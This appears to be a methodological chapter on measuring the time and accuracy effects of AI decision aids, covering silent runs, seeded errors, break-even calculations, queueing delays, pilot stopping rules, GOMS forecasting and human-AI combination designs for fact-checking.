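The unit of work should be a finished result, such as a woman's final answer from breast screening rather than one reading of her mammogram. The required quality needs an exact definition, because the same result can meet or miss a vague limit depending on the calculation. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested software that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. They had set a limit of 5% false positives as a share of all cases, and reported that the software slightly exceeded it, at 7.3%. But they calculated 7.3% from 3 false positives among the 41 benign slides. As a share of all 150 slides, those 3 false positives are 2%, which is within the limit.

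Unaided work has to be timed before the aid is introduced, since exposure to an aid may change how people work without it, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. The timing should cover all the work that ordinary staff do on ordinary days. The average is more useful than the median because it reflects the hours spent on a few very long cases. If the standard deviation is two minutes, 400 timed cases give the average to within about 12 seconds.

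### Running the aid silently

In a silent run, the aid processes current cases but nobody sees its output until the staff have made their own decisions. The organisation can then compare that output with the eventual diagnosis, or with an expert panel's, to measure the aid's sensitivity, specificity and flag rate on the organisation's own cases. Reviewers need to examine some cases where the staff and the aid agreed, as well as those where they differed, or they will miss the errors that both made.

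Saraf and colleagues did something similar with stored slides. Eleven pathologists read the slides without AI while the software analysed them in parallel. The software found all 109 cancers, while the pathologists' majority verdict missed two. The software took up to a minute per slide, or 12 to 18 minutes for a typical case, not counting image uploads. The study's error rates can be used to estimate effort, but it gives no times for the pathologists' work, including how long they would spend on the software's output.

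Staffing plans based on those error rates need to account for how common cancer is in the slides being read and how few benign slides were tested. Nearly three-quarters of the test slides had cancer, so 97% of the software's flags were right. If only 10% of slides had cancer, the same error rates would make about 60% of flags right. The software wrongly flagged 3 of the 41 benign slides, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

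Measuring a specificity near 90% to within 2.3 percentage points takes about 650 non-cases, which a busy service can collect quickly. True cases are harder to find. If one in 100 inputs is a true case, a silent run needs 10,000 inputs to include about 100 true cases, and if the aid flags 90 of those, its sensitivity could be from about 82% to 95%. Testers can add known true cases from the archive, as long as they calculate sensitivity and specificity separately and then weight them by how common the condition is locally.

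### Timing the checks and planting errors

Correct and wrong outputs can take very different amounts of time to check, so each needs its own average. Suppose people take four minutes to confirm a correct draft and nine to sort out a wrong one. The average is 6.5 minutes in a test where half the drafts are wrong, but 4.5 minutes in practice if 10% are wrong. Each test session can end with a short workload questionnaire.

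The silent run also provides real mistakes by the aid to use as seeded errors. These work better than invented errors because they resemble the ones staff will face. Testers mix them with ordinary outputs and withdraw them before anyone acts on them. Staff should know that seeding happens, but not when. The seeded errors should include missing flags as well as wrong ones. Testers can also measure how often checkers reject the correct outputs in the mix.

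Seeding also gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. If checkers catch 30 of 40 seeds (75%) and find 60 real errors in the same month, there were probably about 80 real errors, of which 20 escaped. With only 40 seeds, though, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%, so between 9 and 42 errors could have escaped. If real errors are harder to spot than the seeds, more will have escaped. Using many more seeds narrows the range but makes errors unnaturally common, which may make checkers more watchful than usual.

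### Combining the parts: break-even specificity

The cost equation of Huang and colleagues combines set-up, checking and rework for an aid that drafts a whole answer. For an aid that flags cases, the sum is simpler:

*time per case = flag rate × time if flagged + (1 − flag rate) × time if unflagged*

Suppose readers use an aid with 90% sensitivity on the earlier 10,000 cases, of which 1% are true. Without the aid, reading takes 3 minutes per case, or 500 hours for all 10,000. With the aid, it takes 2.7 minutes for an unflagged case and 5 minutes for a flagged one.

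At 90% specificity, the aid flags 1,080 cases. These take 5,400 minutes and the other 8,920 take 24,084, for a total of 491 hours, 1.7% less than without the aid. At 80% specificity, the aid flags 2,070 cases and the total rises to 529 hours, 5.9% more than without the aid. Each unflagged case saves 0.3 minutes and each flagged case adds 2 minutes, so the aid breaks even when it flags 0.3 ÷ 2.3, or 13%, of cases. That corresponds to a specificity of about 87.7%.

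| Assumptions | Hours for 10,000 cases | Change from 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% specificity, 90% sensitivity, 2.7 and 5 minutes | 491 | −1.7% |
| Specificity 80% | 529 | +5.9% |
| Unflagged cases take 2.8 minutes | 506 | +1.3% |
| Flagged cases take 4 minutes | 473 | −5.3% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 491 | −1.8% |

The third row differs from the first by only six seconds per unflagged case, but that is enough to turn the saving into a loss. Several inputs can also be slightly wrong at once. If specificity is 88% and unflagged cases take 2.8 minutes, total time rises by 2.7%. An organisation whose conclusion changes with such small errors should measure the reading time of unflagged cases more precisely, since those cases make up most of the work.

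In the last row, lowering the sensitivity to 80% doubles the true cases the aid fails to flag, from 10 to 20, but saves slightly more time because there are fewer flags to read. The 0.3 minutes saved on each unflagged case count as a saving only if readers miss no more true cases than before. The total also leaves out work passed on to others, such as recalls. The first row saves 8.6 hours, which nine extra one-hour recalls would cancel.

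### When flags wait for a checker

Adding up minutes gives the effort but not the delay. Suppose that a second person has to confirm every flag and handles ten an hour on average. If flags arrive at random and checking times vary randomly, the standard result from queueing theory is

*average hours until an item comes back = 1 ÷ (items the checker can handle per hour − items arriving per hour)*

When 8 items arrive an hour, each comes back after 0.5 hours on average, including the six minutes of checking. At 9.5 an hour, the average is 2 hours. A 19% rise in arrivals quadruples the delay, although each check takes the same effort, because a checker who is busy 95% of the time has hardly any spare time to clear the backlog after a burst.

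A small drop in the aid's specificity can produce this difference. If the 10,000 cases arrive over 135 working hours, the aid with 90% specificity produces 8 flags an hour. At 88%, it produces about 9.5, and the average delay is nearly two hours. At 87%, it produces 10.2, which is more than the checker can handle, so the backlog keeps growing.

The formula gives long-run averages, so a checker who starts each morning with an empty queue will have shorter delays. If every check takes exactly six minutes, the delay falls from two hours to about one. It is also about an hour if two checkers share one queue of 19 items an hour, half as long as if each had a separate queue of 9.5. However, people with a long queue may hurry, so the delay looks acceptable but they catch fewer errors.

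### The pilot and its stopping rule

In a pilot, an organisation tries the aid on a random selection of its real work. Randomising individual cases gives the most precise comparison of reading times, but readers who switch back and forth may carry habits from aided cases to unaided ones. Randomising whole teams or weeks reduces this problem and makes it easier to trace work passed on to colleagues, but it requires more cases. Missing tasks made METR's second trial hard to interpret, so staff should list their work before they learn which items will have the aid, and the organisation should count every item withdrawn or left unfinished.

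Confirming a small saving takes a very large pilot. If reading times have a standard deviation of two minutes, a pilot needs about 24,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.7% saving in the example, but only about 700 in each group to detect a 10% saving. Detecting a doubling of missed cases from 10 to 20 per 10,000 also takes about 24,000 cases in each group, plus follow-up to find the missed ones. Most pilots will therefore have to rely on seeded errors for evidence on quality. An organisation that forecasts a saving of only one or two per cent needs some other reason to adopt the aid.

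The stopping rule should state which results end the pilot and when the organisation will look at them. Looking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant difference makes a false alarm more likely. If the aid makes no difference and each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five looks is about 14%.

A simple rule for seeded errors could be, for example, to stop the pilot if checkers miss more than 5 of the first 20. If their true catch rate is 90%, the organisation would wrongly stop the pilot about 1% of the time, and if it is only 60%, the organisation would stop about 87% of the time. The organisation also needs a rule for time, such as ending the pilot if a planned analysis shows that total effort has clearly risen without a large enough fall in errors to justify it.

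### Forecasting from the steps of a task

Sometimes an organisation has to choose an aid before it has a working version to test. In that case it can use task analysis, which breaks a job into small steps and estimates how long each takes. The best-known family of methods is GOMS, which stands for goals, operators (elementary actions), methods and selection rules. Its simplest form, the *keystroke-level model*, forecasts the time a task will take by adding up the times for six kinds of step: pressing keys, pointing, moving the hand between devices, drawing, mental preparation and waiting for the system.

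Suppose a doctor checks a fact in a drafted letter by opening the patient's record. With typical times, this might take 6.4 seconds: 1.4 for mental preparation, 0.4 to reach for the mouse, 2.2 to point at two places, 0.4 to click twice and 2 for the record to load. Checking ten facts would take about a minute. The doctor in the earlier referral letter example spent 200 seconds comparing ten facts, so the forecast covers only about a third of the work. The rest is reading and judging, which the model represents only as a brief mental step. Still, the forecast shows that displaying the record beside the draft could save up to a minute per letter.

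*Evaluating the Viability of Additive Models to Predict Task Completion Time* (2026) notes that researchers have usually accepted errors of up to 20% in GOMS forecasts. On a three-minute task, 20% is 36 seconds, twice the 18 seconds the aid in the example saves on an unflagged case. But a comparison of two designs can be more accurate than either forecast if the model makes similar errors on both.

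Gray, John and Atwood (1993), in *Project Ernestine*, forecast how a new workstation would affect a telephone company's operators who handled collect and calling-card calls. The company valued each second of average call time at about $3 million a year. The new workstation displayed a full screen faster and needed fewer keystrokes for most calls. Simply subtracting these time savings suggested that calls would be 4.1 seconds (18.6%) shorter.

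Gray and colleagues used CPM-GOMS, which *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* describes as the most complex GOMS method. It maps which steps can overlap and identifies the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Only changes on this path alter the total time. The model predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower per call. In a separate four-month field trial, with 72,390 calls analyzed, the workstation was 0.65 seconds slower once operators had got used to it, which would have cost almost $2 million a year.

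The model also explained the result. Operators could greet the caller as soon as the first line of information appeared, and the new workstation displayed that line 0.57 seconds later. In one type of call, the design removed two keystrokes that operators had made while the customer was talking, which saved no time, and added one at the end, when everyone had to wait for it. Still, everyone who used the new workstation preferred it, according to *GOMS Meets the Phone Company* (1995). Similarly, if a nurse types while waiting for a patient to answer, an aid that removes the typing may make the visit more pleasant but no shorter.

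The overall forecast was nearly perfect partly because errors cancelled out. Predicted times for individual types of call were off by as much as 63%, and by more than 20% for 8 of the 15 types. Gray and colleagues also chose favourable conditions, with expert operators doing routine work and making few errors. Checking an AI's diagnosis is not routine in this sense, so the result is better evidence for forecasting the time people spend using screens and keys than the time they spend thinking.

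### Simulating branches and delays

A *task-network model* can handle work that branches. Each task has an average duration and a spread, and each branch has a probability or a rule. A computer simulates the job thousands of times, varying the task durations and the branches followed. With a decision aid, for example, a flag might lead to a check, and the check to rework or a colleague. The simulations produce a range of total times, which can account for queues and people who are busy elsewhere.

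Lawless, Laughery and Persensky tested such a forecast in *Using Micro Saint to Predict Performance in a Nuclear Power Plant*, a 1995 report for the US nuclear regulator. They modelled eight two-person crews that followed emergency and routine procedures on paper or on a computer. They took the model's times for the paper procedures from the crews' actual results and used expert judgement to estimate how the computer would change those times.

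The model predicted no significant change in any of six comparisons, but crews were significantly slower with the computer in two. In the first stage of a simulated coolant leak, the average time rose from 378 seconds to 576 with the computer, while the model predicted 445. In the second stage, crews averaged 1,463 seconds with the computer, while the model predicted 490. The model was right about the direction of the change in five of the six comparisons but often wrong by a lot about its size. Other control-room tests of the same software found closer agreement, so the errors may come more from the experts' guesses than from the method. A team can avoid relying on such guesses by timing even a few people with a prototype.

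Recent models predict how long actions take from the perception, thought and movement involved. *ATIM* (2026), a model of action times in digital nuclear control rooms, matched observations that were not used to fit it. But those observations covered the same kinds of operator and task as the fitting data, and predicting times for similar work is easier than predicting them after a new aid changes the work.

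### Predicting designs nobody has tried

Even when the aid exists, a designer could show its probability for every case, reduce that probability to a traffic-light signal, or let the aid decide the clear cases without a person. Testing every version would take too long. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose measuring a single curve, V(x), and using it to calculate how each version would perform.

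V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after the aid reports a probability of *x* that the answer is "true". The aid's probabilities have to be calibrated, so that 70% of the cases it rates at 70% really are true. If the aid decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. When V(x) is lower than this, letting the aid decide is more accurate. To predict the effect of a vaguer message, the designer works out the probability it implies. If 57% of the cases given an amber light are true, the forecast is V(0.57). Economists call V(x) a *sufficient statistic* because the designer needs no other information about how people behave to make the forecast.

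The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the aid's message conveys. If the aid says "70%" both for a group of cases that it rates at 70% and for an even mixture of cases that it rates at 50% and 90%, people would have to do equally well on both groups. This assumption can fail when the person and the aid share evidence. If they know exactly the same things, a person told "50%" about a mixture of certain truths and certain falsehoods would still get every case right, because they could already tell which were true. The same person would be guessing if the aid said "50%" because it was unsure about each case.

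The researchers tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia after seeing GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. They did better than the AI alone only when its probability was between about 33% and 69%. The researchers used this relationship between the AI's probability and participants' accuracy to predict the accuracy of other designs. In September 2024, they tested the predictions on 80,000 judgements from a second group.

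| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides clear cases; people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide all, with a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide all, with the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
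| People decide all, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

Times are averages in seconds over all statements, counting zero for those the AI decided. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The largest error was for people who did not see the AI's probability. They did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI classified with high confidence were also easier for people, which mildly violates the assumption. This error grew to 2.0 points when the researchers recalculated the curve from the second group's data.

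These predictions are much better than those a designer could make by watching people work without the aid. Based on unaided accuracy, a designer would have predicted that people would be right on 61% of the statements with the lowest of the three signals, but with the aid they were right on 73%.

### Adding time to V(x)

V(x) measures accuracy, so a designer who cares about effort must also measure time. The experiment recorded both, and the times change which design looks best. Showing people the AI's probability on unclear cases raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could be chance, and added four seconds per statement. Even if the gain is real, each extra correct answer takes over half an hour of human time. Having people decide everything with the AI's help took 45 seconds per statement and was less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 73.3%.

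Counting human effort also shrinks the range of cases worth giving to people. Suppose a judgement takes 45 seconds. When the AI's confidence is 50%, a person raises accuracy by 12 percentage points, so each extra correct answer takes about six minutes of work. At 65%, the gain is only about two points, and each extra correct answer takes about 40 minutes. A designer who valued a correct answer at 20 minutes of work would let the AI decide the 65% cases, even though people are slightly more accurate on them.

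People put less effort into their own judgements when they saw the AI's probability, but in most cases this barely reduced their accuracy. They spent 3.7 seconds less per statement, and seven seconds less when the probability was above 75%. The accuracy of their own judgement, before combining it with the AI's, fell by an estimated 0.1 points on average, which is within the margin of error, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false.

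A larger problem was that people overrated their own information. According to the researchers' model of how participants combined evidence, correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would have added 0.1. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment showed the opposite pattern, so an organisation should find out which error its own staff make before designing training.

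The same curve can forecast the effect of a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, would be right on 86.4% of statements when working alone with web search. The most accurate design would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and they would add 0.4 percentage points to accuracy, down from 2.3. At 45 seconds per judgement, each extra correct answer would take about 26 minutes of human work instead of 15. If people judged every statement while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone.

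This projection is less certain than the tested predictions because nobody has run the experiment with Sol. It assumes that people would do as well on the cases where Sol has low confidence as they did on those where GPT-4o had low confidence. But statements that are hard for a newer model with web search may well be hard for a person with a search engine, in which case people would add even less. The answer key is also imperfect. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

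The method has also had a fairly easy test, because participants' unaided judgements were only weakly related to the AI's. A radiologist and software that read the same image share much more evidence. A hospital could still measure V(x) for its own staff, but it should test at least one prediction in a pilot before relying on the others.

### How estimates go wrong

Even careful measurements can be misleading if they cover only enthusiastic volunteers. In the 10,000-case example, if volunteers handle a flagged case in five minutes but the whole department averages six, the forecast saving of 1.7% becomes an increase of 1.9%. Timing a random sample of staff, including reluctant ones, avoids this error.

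Early results can understate or overstate an aid's benefit because users are still new to it. In the telephone trial, the new workstation was 8.8% slower in the first month and between 3.6% and 6.4% slower in the next three, so a one-month trial would have overstated the slowdown. But checking may get worse as users become familiar with the aid, so testers should keep seeding errors until the end of the pilot and compare the last weeks with the first.

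Test cases are often easier than real ones because researchers leave out awkward cases. Saraf and colleagues excluded slides with severe folds, poor staining or large areas out of focus. Even among the slides they kept, folds or staining faults caused all three false alarms. A laboratory still has to deal with its bad slides, so its flag rate is likely to be higher than in the test. A silent run should therefore include every case in the order it arrives and count those the aid cannot process.

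The forecast can also change the workload. A manager who expects a saving may cut staff or raise targets before it appears, as happened at the software firm that asked engineers to double their output. People who had five minutes for each flag in the pilot may then have three. Total time will match or beat the forecast, and only the number of seeded errors they miss will show that checking has got worse.

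Finally, the supplier may update the model, or the images it receives may change. The flag rate gives an early warning because staff can count flags without knowing the right answers. In the example, the aid should flag 10.8% of cases. With 1,000 cases a week, the weekly rate would usually vary between about 9% and 13% by chance alone, so a week above the break-even rate of 13% is worth investigating. But the flag rate barely changes when the aid misses more true cases, because they account for only 90 of every 1,080 flags. If an update halved the aid's sensitivity, the rate would fall only from 10.8% to about 10.4%. To detect such a drop in sensitivity, the organisation has to run each new version on a stored set of known true cases before staff see its output.
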